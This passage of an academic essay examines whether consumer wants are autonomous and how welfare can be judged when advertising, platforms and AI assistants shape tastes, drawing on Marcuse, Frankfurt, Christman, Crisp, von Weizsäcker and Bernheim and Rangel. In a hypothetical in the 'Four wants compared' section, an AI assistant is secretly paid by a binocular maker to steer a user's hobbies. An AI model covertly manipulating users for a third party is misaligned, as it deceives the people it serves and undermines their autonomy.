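The most damaging objection is that the theory can explain any outcome. It attributes workers' misery to oppression and their contentment to indoctrination. Even rebels don't count as evidence against it, because Adorno and Horkheimer say that the industry notes how each rebel deviates and then owns him. The philosopher Bruce Baugh summed up the view of popular art as "Mass art pleases, and what pleases, pacifies," a line quoted in a Perlego study guide.

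We would expect to find contented people in both a well-indoctrinated society and a reasonably good one, so their contentment is equally poor evidence for and against Marcuse. Yet he uses it to support his view, writing that when people spontaneously reproduce the needs society has imposed on them, this only shows how well the controls work.

*Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) quotes Geuss's demand that a critical theory be capable of being true or false, and that we know what would show it to be false. His own test suggests an experiment. A researcher could pick half of the mouthwash customers at random, show them the company's plans for making people anxious about their breath, and compare the two groups' purchases over the next year. If the informed customers buy just as much and say they are glad to, the charge of a false need fails for mouthwash. A theorist could still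 reply that these customers were not yet free enough to judge, so the researcher would have to settle beforehand what counts as free enough.

This makes the theory testable for one want at a time. It doesn't help much in testing Marcuse's claim about an entire way of life, since nobody can assign half a population to a different society and ask which society people prefer.

### Personalized output

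Adorno and Horkheimer contrasted the telephone, which lets the caller speak, with the radio, which makes everyone listen to the same programmes without being able to reply. A chatbot is more like the telephone. It can write a woman a detective story set in her own town, and if she dislikes the ending, she can ask for another. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) stresses that such systems generate culture rather than merely transmit it. Taken literally, the claim that everyone gets the same thing is false for these systems.

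Several recent writers think the theory survives anyway. Carrasco-Campos (2025), in *Capitalismo de plataformas y cultura administrada*, calls personalization an updated form of standardization. Drawing on the media theorist Christian Fuchs, he argues that platforms personalize users for the market, by turning them into profiles whose behaviour firms can predict, rather than personalizing content for users. Jha et al. make a similar case about music, arguing that recommendations and curated playlists give listeners an illusion of having their own taste while enforcing commercial sameness. Mao puts less weight on sameness and argues that control has moved from the content to people's attention and memory. Cinema and television held millions of people's attention on the same sequence at once, whereas a platform records what each person does and keeps adjusting what it shows her.

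All three works are theoretical, and none measures how similar the output is. Still, there is a plausible way that generative AI could make output more alike. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. *The Vibe-Automation of Automation* (2026) argues that this pushes chatbots towards competent but bland work, and calls this the "Beige Box" problem. If seven in ten raters prefer a happy ending, the system may learn to write happy endings for everyone who doesn't ask for something else. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* (2025) adds that such systems discard anything distinctive about a person that is in neither the model nor the prompt.

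The woman with the detective story chose the town and the ending. She probably didn't specify the pacing or how clever the detective should be, so those are likely to follow general taste. That would fit the term pseudo-individuality fairly closely. It isn't inevitable, because she can ask for more changes, and a system that remembers her reactions can learn some preferences she never thought to mention. *Variance reduction in output from generative AI* also allows that some people will find the results unsatisfying and stop using them, a possibility that Adorno and Horkheimer hardly considered.

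One could test the personalization by collecting the stories that a thousand users received, removing the names and places, and checking whether the plots vary less than those of the novels the same people would have picked for themselves. If they do, the personalization is mostly superficial. If they vary just as much, a defender of the theory might say that all the stories still serve to keep people using the product. But then no story could count against the theory, and a story meant to keep someone using the product can still suit that person's tastes.

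Even a clear result would not settle whether the need is false. A standardized product can meet a need that Marcuse considered true, as bread does, and a system that catered perfectly to real differences in taste could still reconcile users to lives they would otherwise try to change. It is also unclear what would count as benefiting people through entertainment. Kommers and Holtzman (2026) observe in *AI as Entertainment* that AI researchers have organized their field around developing and evaluating intelligence, and have little idea what success would mean for AI that entertains.

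Geuss's test is more useful for this purpose, but personalization makes it harder to apply, because no single newspaper article can cover every user's history with the system. A general notice that recommendations depend on past behaviour would not explain how a man came to want a particular watch. Unlike any advertiser in Marcuse's day, the provider may well have records that could explain this, but it has little reason to show them to him if it earns money when he buys the watch.

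## When a want counts as the consumer's own

Geuss asked whether a person would keep a want after learning how she came to have it. Philosophers who study autonomy, or self-government, have developed more exact tests of when a desire is someone's own. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) accepts that nobody is entirely self-made, as Hayek did when he pointed to our taste for literature. But Christman notes that moral and political theories still presume that people's preferences are in some important way their own. The claim that markets benefit people by giving them what they want rests on the same assumption.

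### Endorsement, history and availability

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential test in a 1971 article. He distinguished a first-order desire, such as the desire to smoke, from a second-order desire, which is a desire about what to desire. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that, for Frankfurt, a person's will is the desire that moves her to act. She has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will, and her will is free when that desire is the one that moves her.

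Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe Frankfurt's comparison of two drug addicts. One wants not to want the drug, but his craving is too strong. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires wins. An economist who watched both men buy the drug would record the same revealed preference for each. For Frankfurt, neither man's will is free, because one acts against his second-order volition and the other has none.

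Someone may have implanted the second-order preference too, so moving to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, as Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*. Suppose a cosmetics company persuades a woman to want an expensive face cream and to admire women who spend a lot on their skin. She now wants the cream and is glad that she wants it. A third-order preference that approved of the second-order one would raise the same question. Requiring all her desires to fit together doesn't help either, because, as Christman points out, brainwashers could make a person's entire life coherent. Frankfurt may have seen part of the problem. In a passage quoted in notes from Pomona College, he says a person can feel unfree if her will matches her second-order volitions by "only a happy chance". A match that a company arranged isn't her own doing either.

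Christman therefore looked at how the desire developed. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. In simpler words, a desire is autonomous if:

1. the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her self-reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

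A woman's desire for a face cream does not count as her own if she would have objected to the company's plans for her self-image while it was carrying them out, even if she is happy with the cream now.

But the problem of implanted preferences comes back in the second and third conditions. A cult can train its members to welcome the training. Christman can reply that such training inhibits reflection. That seems right for a cult, but it is less clear for a strict religious school, or for ten years with an assistant that praises every decision its user makes. Someone has to decide which influences leave a person fit to judge. Mele also noticed that the rationality condition covers only how a desire developed, so a desire could qualify even if the person can no longer think sensibly about it. Christman wrote to Mele that he also wanted to require the person to be rational now.

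In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster calls preferences adaptive when they adjust to what is available without the person intending it, as when the fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. He proposed that if someone's preferences are autonomous, a change in the available options should never reverse their ranking of two things. Suppose a woman prefers housework to engineering while no college will admit her, but would prefer engineering if one did. Her preference for housework fails this test. Elster made an exception for people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have, as the Stoics recommended.

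Adapting without meaning to can be healthy, though. A violinist who injures her hand may find after a few years that she would rather teach than perform, and it would be odd to tell her her love of teaching isn't her own. Elster's test also doesn't fit Galbraith's worry very well, because sellers usually try to make people want something they can have. The test is more relevant to an assistant that mentions three holidays out of three hundred, since people may lose interest in the kinds of holiday they never see.

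### Arrington and Crisp on advertising

Two philosophers argued in the 1980s about whether advertising violates autonomy. The answer also affects whether buyers are responsible for the consequences of their purchases. Vaidya observes in the textbook chapter *Advertising, Marketing, and the Consumer* that someone who knowingly buys a polluting hair product is responsible for the pollution, but perhaps not if the advertising overrode her choice.

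Arrington, in *Advertising and Behavior Control* (1982), defended the advertisers. His argument was roughly this:

1. An advertisement violates a buyer's autonomy only if it gives him a desire he disowns, leads him to choose irrationally, makes him act compulsively, or controls him.
2. People accept most of the desires they get from advertisements, and often buy the same product again without regret.
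3. Advertisements often give information relevant to desires people already have, including desires for feelings such as adventure.
4. Most buyers could act otherwise if they knew of a good reason to.
5. Advertisers appeal to desires that buyers already have and don't try to supply every condition for a purchase, so they influence buyers without controlling them.
6. So advertising does not usually violate autonomy.

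Crisp, in *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire* (1987), disagreed on all four counts. His target was persuasive advertising, by which he meant subliminal messages, constant repetition, and images that link a product to unconscious desires for things like sex or status. He argued that:

1. Many people have a strong second-order desire that others not manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason.
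2. Persuasive advertising manipulates them in this way, because it makes them buy for reasons they are unaware of and couldn't accept as good ones.
3. A desire that people would repudiate on these grounds is not autonomous, and buying for such reasons involves no real decision.
4. So persuasive advertising overrides autonomy, which is wrong if other things are equal.

Crisp answered Arrington's account of control well. He imagined an evil genius who puts electrodes in a man's brain and makes him dance a jig by exploiting the man's existing desire for power. The genius plainly controls the dancer, even though he hasn't supplied every condition for the dance. Crisp was also right that repeat purchases prove little, since very effective manipulation would produce them too.

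But Crisp needed evidence that advertising works through hidden reasons, and he had little. Both men cited a New Jersey cinema that supposedly sold far more ice cream by flashing messages too briefly for the audience to notice. Aylsworth points out in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that every attempt to replicate the experiment failed and that it was apparently a hoax. Crisp also suggested that if some people say they don't mind being manipulated, this may itself show how deeply they have been manipulated. This suggestion has the same fault as Marcuse's treatment of contentment.

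Aylsworth thinks Crisp condemns too much. In one of Aylsworth's examples, Samantha has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist to help her by whatever means he likes. If he succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, he has bypassed her reason, but it is hard to see how he has violated her autonomy. In another, Ricardo has said he wants to read more varied news, and a website gets him to do so by subtly suggesting that it will make him sexier. By Christman's test, the resulting desires can be autonomous if Samantha and Ricardo would accept how they acquired them. Aylsworth still condemns most manipulative advertising, because people would rarely agree to let a company alter their desires just so it can make money.

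### Manipulation and disclosure

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation in *Online Manipulation* (2018) as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". An influence is hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. In a 2019 companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions.

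Suppose a gym wants a member to renew. It could rationally persuade her by telling her what each visit costs or offering a discount, which she could weigh for herself. It could coerce her by threatening to publish her medical records. She would have no acceptable alternative, but she would know what was happening and could explain later why she gave in. Or it could manipulate her by using software to detect that she feels worst about her body late on Sunday evenings and sending the offer then. She would probably think she had simply decided to renew.

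Education is harder to separate from manipulation, because a teacher also shapes what pupils want, often before they can judge it. Arrington thought that a brainwasher arranges all the conditions necessary for a belief, whereas a teacher leaves room for her students' own interests. But a clever brainwasher might also use what his victim is already inclined to think. Crisp's distinction is better. He says that a student can accept that she holds a belief because of her education and still hold it, whereas a victim of brainwashing could not keep his belief if he accepted how he came to have it.

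If manipulation has to be hidden, the gym could stop manipulating its member by telling her what it is doing. A general notice saying that offers "may be personalised" would not be enough. She would need to know, while she was deciding, what was affecting her decision.

Even full disclosure may not be enough. Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be open, as in a guilt trip. When a mother sighs that she will be fine alone at Christmas, her son knows what she is doing, and he books the train anyway. Klenk therefore defines manipulation as careless influence rather than hidden influence. The manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any good reasons. By this definition, the gym would still be manipulating its member if it wrote, "We are sending this now because you dislike your body on Sundays." The definition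 also fits software trained purely to sell, because it would give customers good reasons only when those sold best.

Disclosure can also let people disown a want without getting rid of it. Crisp thought that if someone had told the cinema audience about the hidden messages, they would probably have gone on craving ice cream, though they would have resented it. Experiments are needed to show how much disclosure changes what people buy. More generally, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that showing that manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy requires empirical testing.

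### Four wants compared

Suppose a woman loves novels because of a teacher she had at school. A smoker craves cigarettes but wishes she didn't. A man tells his AI assistant that his weekends feel empty. It suggests birdwatching, and he comes to love it. In one version, a binocular maker secretly pays the assistant's provider for every new birdwatcher. In the other, nobody pays, but the assistant uses exactly the same words.

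| | Novels | Cigarettes | Birdwatching, paid assistant | Birdwatching, unpaid assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the person endorse the want? (Frankfurt) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would the person accept its history? (Christman) | Yes, unless she objects to how she was taught | Probably not | Only if he wouldn't have minded the payment | Probably |
| Is it free of adaptation to limited options? (Elster) | Yes, unless the school offered little else | Yes | Doubtful if the assistant left out things he might have preferred | Yes, if it gave him a fair choice |
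| Is it free of hidden influence? (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, as far as the craving itself goes | No | Yes, unless the assistant has some other hidden aim |

The smoker shows why Elster's test isn't enough by itself. She still craves cigarettes when she can't get any, so unlike the fox, she hasn't adapted her wants to what is available. But she would rather not have the craving.

Frankfurt's test can't distinguish the two birdwatchers, because the man is equally glad of his hobby in both versions. Christman's test can, but the result depends on how the man reacts when he hears about the payment. He might not mind, or he might be furious, especially if the assistant had brought up his late father's love of the countryside. If he doesn't mind, the hobby is his own even though the provider deceived him. Whether the influence was wrong is a separate question from whether the want is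 his, just as a man's love for his wife can be his own even if he met her through a friend's lie.

His buying binoculars is also weaker evidence that he will enjoy them, because an assistant that earns a commission may suggest birdwatching to almost anybody. The commission hardly matters if he is still getting up at dawn to watch birds five years later.

### Describing values instead of ranking preferences

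All these tests start with a want and depend on how the person regards it or how it arose. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems and institutions should record more than wants from the start. A preference ranking can show that a man puts his career before his relationships, but not whether he is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Economists sometimes exclude choices that people make while addicted or badly informed. The paper argues that economists can't work out which choices to exclude from preferences alone, so they have to bring in a view from elsewhere about what is good for people.

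Writing people's values down in ordinary language doesn't solve this. After a long conversation with an assistant, it is hard to tell which preferences a user would have reported on his own and which he merely accepted when the assistant suggested them. If the birdwatcher's assistant notes that he "values nature", it may be recording its own suggestion.

Edelman and colleagues recommend what they call thick models of value, which set rules for what can count as a value, much as grammar sets rules for sentences without determining what anyone says. They describe four kinds of rule, which designers can combine. The first admits only things that matter to someone as part of living well, and excludes mere means such as getting rich. The second requires a value to come from real situations or social practices. The third tests whether a value stays useful across many people and circumstances. The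 fourth accepts a new value only if it improves on an old one from the person's own point of view, for example by accounting for something the old one missed.

Researchers have tried one such method, Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviewed people about hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her that the Bible forbids abortion. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judged which values were wiser to follow in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

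That is encouraging about fairness, but it doesn't show whether the values the chatbot recorded were people's own. Its questions might have helped people notice what they already cared about, or they might have planted those values. This is the problem of the implanted preference again. Edelman and colleagues list how to tell real moral assistance from subtle manipulation among their open questions, and they describe the whole approach as still mostly theoretical.

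The approach also suits some purchases better than others. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes and passing fads, but much of what people buy is a matter of taste. Someone who prefers raspberry yogurt to strawberry usually has no deeper reason. A richer record would be more useful to the birdwatcher. If he cares about being outdoors and paying close attention to things, he can ask whether he needs the £900 binoculars or whether a second-hand pair would do just as well.

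They also suggest that AI intermediaries could negotiate for large groups of consumers and pay suppliers according to how much they help customers flourish, judged by the customers' own values. A binocular maker would earn more from a man who still enjoys birdwatching next spring than from one who has left his binoculars in a cupboard. The maker would have a reason to care whether the hobby suits him, but also to influence what he tells the intermediary he values.

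## Judging welfare when tastes change

Even if the birdwatcher's hobby is entirely his own, we can still ask whether he is better off for having taken it up. To answer that, we have to compare his life under one set of tastes with his life under another. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker likens judging an economy by preferences it has helped to form to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this difficulty explains why economists have clung to the assumption that preferences are fixed.

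### Two holidays and two tastes

We can write a person's utility as *U(x; t)*, where *x* is what she gets and *t* is her taste. Textbook models hold *t* fixed, but here it depends partly on what firms produce and how they sell it.

Suppose a woman can spend her summer holiday camping (A) or on a cruise (B), at the same price. A cruise company then runs a campaign that makes ships look glamorous and tents look shabby. Her utilities are:

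| | Camping (A) | Cruise (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Taste before the campaign | 10 | 6 |
| Taste after the campaign | 5 | 9 |

A woman who went camping last year books a cruise this year, after her tastes have changed. The switch lowers her welfare by 4 units if we judge it by her old tastes, but raises it by 4 if we judge it by her new ones.

We cannot judge whether she is better off by comparing the 10 she used to get with the 9 she gets now, because they come from different rows and we cannot learn from her purchases whether both rows use the same units. If they do, she lost 5 when the campaign spoiled camping for her and got back 4 from the cruise, so she is slightly worse off. If we double the second row, to 10 and 18, she makes exactly the same choices after the campaign, yet she seems to have gained 8. For this reason, von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*,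 treats utilities under different tastes as not comparable. He counts a change as an improvement only if the person gets something better by the taste she has at that moment.

The economist John Harsanyi wrote about changing tastes in *Welfare Economics of Variable Tastes* (1953). He later proposed a method for comparing the welfare of different people that could also be applied to one person at two times. An observer imagines being each person in turn, with that person's tastes as well as her circumstances, and asks which he would rather be. If a woman's taste in holidays has changed, he would choose between being a keen camper in a tent and a keen cruiser on a ship. The question makes sense, and people answer similar ones about themselves, as when a man says he was happier before he cared about money. But the observer can't answer it from her purchases alone. He needs to know what each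 holiday is like for her, and if he loves camping himself, he may only be reporting his own taste.

### Judging by the old taste or the new one

The woman has lost 4, judged by her initial taste. This standard is appealing because the cruise company can't tamper with a taste she had before its campaign. But much of education would fail the same test. A pupil who preferred comics to Trollope until her teacher changed her mind is worse off by her initial taste. It is also unclear which taste is the initial one. The woman may love camping because her parents took her when she was five, or because of an earlier campaign by a tent maker.

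Von Weizsäcker adds a political objection. People tend to favour what they are used to, so he expects democratic majorities to vote for the status quo. In his view, markets let "preference entrepreneurs" launch products that most people would have rejected in advance but are later glad to have.

That argument rests on judging the products by final tastes, by which the woman has gained 4. This yardstick makes good practical sense because she has to take her holiday with the tastes she has now, and sending her back to a tent she dislikes would do her no good. But by the same yardstick, every campaign that works counts as an improvement. The cruise company could describe itself as a preference entrepreneur, and so could anyone who got people to like something worthless. Albert and Hahnel point out that a close match between what people want and what the economy supplies may be merely a sign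 of social stability.

### Counting only what both tastes favour

A more cautious rule is to call a change an improvement only if the result is better by both the old taste and the new one. This rule can't rank the cruise against camping, but it can still rank other options. If a campsite with hot showers is worth 12 to her by the old taste and 7 by the new one, it beats the ordinary campsite on both.

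Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, turned this idea into a general theory. They wanted to base welfare judgments on people's choices, even inconsistent ones, without guessing at the purposes behind them. In their definition, a person unambiguously chooses *x* over *y* if she never picks *y* when *x* is available. They proved that this relation can't contain cycles, and that any other rule of this kind either makes fewer distinctions or sometimes overrules what the person chose.

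Their theory depends on "ancillary conditions", features of a situation that may affect what a person chooses but that a planner should ignore when judging the result, such as which option is the default or whether someone has just mentioned a large number. If a person chooses consistently under each condition, the rule amounts to checking whether she would make the same choice under all of them.

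The theory can also measure the disagreement in money. Suppose the figures in the table show what each holiday is worth to her in hundreds of pounds. Switching to the cruise would make her better off by both tastes if she were given more than £400 to take it, and worse off by both if she had to pay more than £400 extra. Between those amounts, the rule gives no verdict. Bernheim and Rangel show that when only the ancillary conditions change, the effect on welfare is always ambiguous. So if a campaign is an ancillary condition, their rule can never show that the campaign by itself made her better or worse off.

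Bernheim and Rangel suggest separating conditions that affect the choosing from conditions that affect the experience. Suppose a woman who usually camps books a cruise after an advertising campaign. If a friend booked the holiday for her, the default on the booking website would no longer matter, but the food on the ship still would. The campaign could be either kind of condition, depending on what it did. If it merely made cruises the first holiday she thought of, it would be like the default. If it made her embarrassed to be seen in a tent, she would feel embarrassed at the campsite whoever did the booking, so the friend would be choosing between a cruise and camping with embarrassment. In *Endogenous Preferences*, Bowles (1998) says that a preference must last long enough to explain what people do at other times and in other situations. This gives a practical check: if she goes back to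 camping as soon as the advertisements stop, the campaign probably never changed her taste.

The rule gets weaker as persuasion gets better, because every new taste a seller can produce must also agree on which option is better. If a chatbot could bring someone to prefer any holiday to any other, depending on how the conversation went, no holiday would be unambiguously better than another. Bernheim and Rangel foresaw a similar problem, writing that inconsistency across every conceivable situation might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They thought one would then have to exclude some choices, such as those people make while someone is confusing or manipulating them.

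### Informed and second-order preferences

Analysts need a reason to leave a choice out of a welfare judgment, and the reason Bernheim and Rangel develop furthest is that the person misunderstood her options. American visitors to Britain sometimes step in front of cars because they look only to the left, so stepping out is not evidence that they want to be hit. Other evidence, such as a simple test of what the person knew, can show that a choice rested on this kind of mistake.

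By this standard, the verdict on the cruise depends on what she learned from the campaign. If it falsely promised that the ship never rolls, we should ignore the choice she made afterwards, and she has lost 4. If it truthfully reported that her usual campsite floods every August, we should ignore her earlier choice, and she has gained 4. But if it only showed attractive people laughing on a deck, she may have no false beliefs, in which case both choices count and there is no verdict. The informed-preference standard handles lies and ignorance well, but a lot of persuasion changes what people care about without changing their beliefs.

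Another approach is to ask which taste she would rather have. Bernheim and Rangel reply that a choice between choices is just another choice, made at a particular time and under particular conditions. Before the campaign she might want to stay a camper, and after it she might be glad to have become someone who goes on cruises. Her second-order preference would then have reversed along with her taste. Asking for a third-order preference raises the same question, as it did for the tests of autonomy.

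Second-order preferences help when they stay the same while tastes change. If she has always disliked caring about status, and still does, she can say that the campaign gave her a taste she doesn't want and left her worse off. But this works because her second-order preference has stayed fixed. Von Weizsäcker likewise objects that economists who use higher-level preferences to evaluate lower-level ones are again assuming fixed preferences, only one level up.

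### Stigler and Becker's denial

The Chicago economists George Stigler and Gary Becker would have objected to the table. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed treating tastes as stable over time and much the same for everyone. They attributed differences in behavior to differences in prices, incomes and what people have learned. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at enjoying it, but on this view her underlying taste hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker thought that explaining a purchase by a change in taste explained nothing, since one could explain any purchase that way. Von Weizsäcker partly agrees. He writes that saying a man prefers chocolate ice cream adds nothing to the observation that the man picks it over vanilla. But he thinks economists still need preferences to say how well a free society works.

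Stigler and Becker could replace the taste *t* with *k*, which stands for what the woman knows and has learned to enjoy. Both rows of the table then come from a single utility function, so we may compare 10 with 9 and conclude that the campaign lowered her utility by 1. But this assumes that the comparison is possible and doesn't explain how anyone knows that the second number is 9 and not 18.

Choices could provide the evidence in one situation, when people foresee how their tastes will change. A man who takes up the violin knowing that he will come to love practising has compared his life without that love to his life with it, and picked the second. Becker's later theory of rational addiction relies on people looking ahead in this way. The woman made no such decision, since she just happened to see the advertisements.

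Becker himself did not always talk as if tastes were fixed. Bowles quotes a 1995 column in which Becker said the system of government payments to the poor "corrupts the values transmitted to children".

### Improvements that can't go in a circle

Von Weizsäcker's own solution avoids comparing utilities across tastes. He asks whether a person could get from one position to another by steps that she considers improvements at the time she takes them. A woman used to tents may refuse a cruise, but she might prefer a cabin to a tent. Once she is used to cabins, she might prefer a houseboat, and after a few summers on a houseboat, she might prefer a cruise. If such a path leads from the tent to the cruise and none leads back, von Weizsäcker would call the cruise superior.

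Judging welfare by a series of improvements only makes sense if the series can never return to its starting point. Von Weizsäcker found that, given some further assumptions, it can't if preferences are adaptive, meaning that if a person who is used to *x* prefers *y*, she will still prefer *y* to *x* once she is used to *y*. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Someone who always tires of what she has doesn't meet this condition, and could keep switching between the same few holidays forever, preferring each new one to the last. Elster used the same term for cases like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and treated such adaptation as a threat to autonomy. But for von Weizsäcker, we can judge welfare only because people tend to favour what they have.

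A simplified version of his proof shows why. Write *t(x)* for the taste a person has once she is used to *x*, and assume that anything gives her the most utility when she is used to it. If she moves from *x₀* to *x₁* because she prefers it, then

*U(x₀; t(x₀)) < U(x₁; t(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; t(x₁))*

The first inequality holds because *x₁* is better by the taste she starts with, and the second because she then gets used to *x₁*. The same thing happens at every later step. Her utility from what she is used to keeps rising, so she can never return to *x₀*. This version compares utilities across tastes, but von Weizsäcker offers it just to aid intuition, and his full proof uses only rankings.

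The full proof needs other assumptions, including that people always want more and that small changes in goods or tastes don't suddenly reverse a preference. He gives a counterexample with just three baskets:

| Used to | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

A consumer's preferences are adaptive if, whenever she moves to a new basket of goods, she goes on preferring it to the one she left. She can still move from basket A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Von Weizsäcker (2014) states in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* that, under suitable assumptions, series of improvements avoid going in circles if and only if preferences are adaptive.

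But his main results assume that only the person's own past consumption changes her tastes. He has sketched an extension to influence between people, but a seller's campaign is a harder case because it can change her taste before she has tried anything. After the cruise company's campaign, the woman will pay up to £400 extra to switch from camping to the cruise. If a tent maker then restores her old taste, she will pay up to £400 extra to switch back. She considers each switch an improvement, yet she ends up camping again and as much as £800 poorer. This could happen even if her own habits met von Weizsäcker's condition.

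His theory is therefore better suited to habits than to persuasion. As evidence that habits work this way, he cites studies of demand in which people who have bought a lot of something tend to want more of it later. Even for habits, ranking every basket requires the further assumption that a person on a given budget will end up buying the same things whatever tastes she began with. This assumption fails if people who start out camping keep camping while people with the same budget who start out taking cruises keep taking cruises. He accepts that people may then settle on something better than the nearby alternatives but not the best they could have had.

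He also assumes that people prefer a series of improvements to staying where they are, even when they know the improvements will change their tastes. This seems right if the improvements last, but it doesn't cover a free month of excellent coffee that leaves someone unable to enjoy her usual brand.

### What the first welfare theorem still shows

The first welfare theorem survives when tastes are endogenous, but its conclusion is narrower than it looks. Let *x\** be what everyone gets in a competitive equilibrium, and *t\** the tastes that this equilibrium has produced. Each person has bought the best basket she can afford according to *t\**. The usual proof then works as before, as long as we hold *t\** fixed, so there is no feasible allocation *x* for which

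*U(x; t\*) ≥ U(x\*; t\*)*

for everyone, with a strict inequality for at least one person. In words, the equilibrium is efficient relative to the tastes it produced.

In a country where everyone, like the woman, picks up the tastes of the people around them, there could be one equilibrium in which everyone camps and another in which everyone goes on cruises. In either one, switching to the other kind of holiday would leave each person 4 worse off by their current tastes. Both equilibria are efficient, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. It can't show that moving from one to the other was progress, or that the second is efficient by the tastes people had in the first.

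The theorem gives even less support to a market in which sellers try to change tastes. It assumes that firms take prices as given, which means that each can already sell as much as it likes at the going price. Such a firm has no reason to pay for a campaign to change tastes, though tastes may still change for other reasons, such as habit or imitation.

Bernheim and Rangel proved a version of the theorem that makes almost no assumptions about how consumers choose. If firms maximise profits and we count every choice as evidence of welfare, a competitive equilibrium is efficient even if consumers constantly contradict themselves. But an allocation counts as efficient here unless there is another that everybody unambiguously chooses over it. The more each person's choices conflict, the easier that test is to pass, and if sellers could persuade people of anything, nearly every allocation would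 pass. The guarantee no longer holds if we exclude choices that people made while someone was misleading them, which Bernheim and Rangel describe as a new class of potential market failures.

We could ask for more than efficiency at given tastes. Albert and Hahnel think a good match between supply and desire deserves credit if people's preferences are developing along an optimal path. But to say which path is optimal, we need a way to compare tastes, which we still lack.

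We can judge some of the harm from changed tastes without such a comparison. Bowles argues that endogenous preferences cause a kind of market failure because one person's tastes affect other people in ways that no contract covers. A taste for smoking harms others, for example, while a norm of generosity benefits them. If the new cruise ships pollute the air in a port, residents are worse off by their own tastes, which the campaign didn't change. We can count their loss without deciding whether the woman is better off. Bowles wanted a broader welfare economics that included these effects, and he recognised that it would have to deal with liberals' long-standing reluctance to rank some ends above others.

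### Restating the theorems for advanced AI

In papers from 2026, Perrier tries to state what the welfare theorems would require in an economy with advanced AI. The first, *Post-AGI Economies*, extends the standard model with rights that protect people's autonomy and an "institutional state" that covers matters such as liability and the rules on manipulation. It then lists seven conditions under which a competitive equilibrium is efficient. One is that nobody can manipulate another person's beliefs or how her preferences form, unless prices compensate for the manipulation or institutions govern it.

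Under these conditions, the ordinary proof works almost unchanged. The result is useful as a checklist, and Perrier describes it as a diagnostic. But it mostly assumes that something else has already dealt with manipulation. If that assumption fails, the proof no longer guarantees that the market is efficient, though it may still be. The theorem also compares only allocations under the same institutions, so we can't use it to judge whether banning some form of persuasion would make people better off.

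Perrier suggests that a corrective charge, like a tax on pollution, could repair the problem. The charge would reflect how the manipulator's action affects the other person's welfare. In the holiday example, if we use the woman's old taste, the cruise company should pay 4, because its campaign led her to switch, which lowered her welfare by 4. If we use her new taste, the company should receive a subsidy of 4. If we can compare the two rows, it should pay 1. The model gives each person a welfare function but no rule for choosing between these answers, so a regulator would have to choose a measure of welfare before setting the charge.

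The companion paper, also called *Post-AGI Economies*, deals with the second welfare theorem, which in its classical form says that under suitable conditions a government can achieve any efficient allocation by redistributing money and leaving the rest to markets. Perrier points out that persuasion can upset this plan if it comes after the government hands out the money but before people spend it. Suppose the plan gives the woman enough for the camping holiday she would have chosen. If the cruise company then persuades her to book a cruise instead, the market no longer produces the allocation the government intended.

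Perrier's conditions rule this out, but they are necessary only for the standard method of proof, and there may be other ways to make such a plan work. The paper treats some changes in taste as benign, including those that come from public information or a person's own "admissible" learning, and any that leave the planned basket as the best one she can afford. Under that last provision, it would be benign to persuade a poor family to be content with the small flat the plan assigns them. The provision makes sense if the only question is whether the plan will hold. It fails as a definition of harmless influence, because it would also cover the stranger who persuades Ann and Ben to like the drinks they already have.

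Ruan keeps the theorems but proposes measuring something's value by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. For the two holidays, we would ask, for example, which does more for the woman's health and relationships. A campaign could change what she likes without changing the answer. But Ruan deliberately offers no formula. If camping is better for her health and the cruise is better for her marriage, somebody has to decide which matters more. The campaign may still influence the result if she decides, but leaving the decision to an expert means she is no longer the judge of what is good for her. Sugden proposes judging an economy by what people are free to obtain, which avoids this choice.

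## Defending markets by opportunity instead of preference

The economist Robert Sugden defends markets without assuming that anyone knows what is good for people, or even that people know what they want. *The opportunity criterion* (Sugden, 2004) proposes a version of consumer sovereignty for people whose preferences are incoherent, and his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018) gives the fullest account of it. He thinks markets are valuable because they let people get whatever they want and are willing to pay for. If a woman wants to go camping this year and on a cruise next year, a good market lets her buy each holiday when she wants it, and nobody has to decide which preference was better.

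### Why Sugden doesn't look for true preferences

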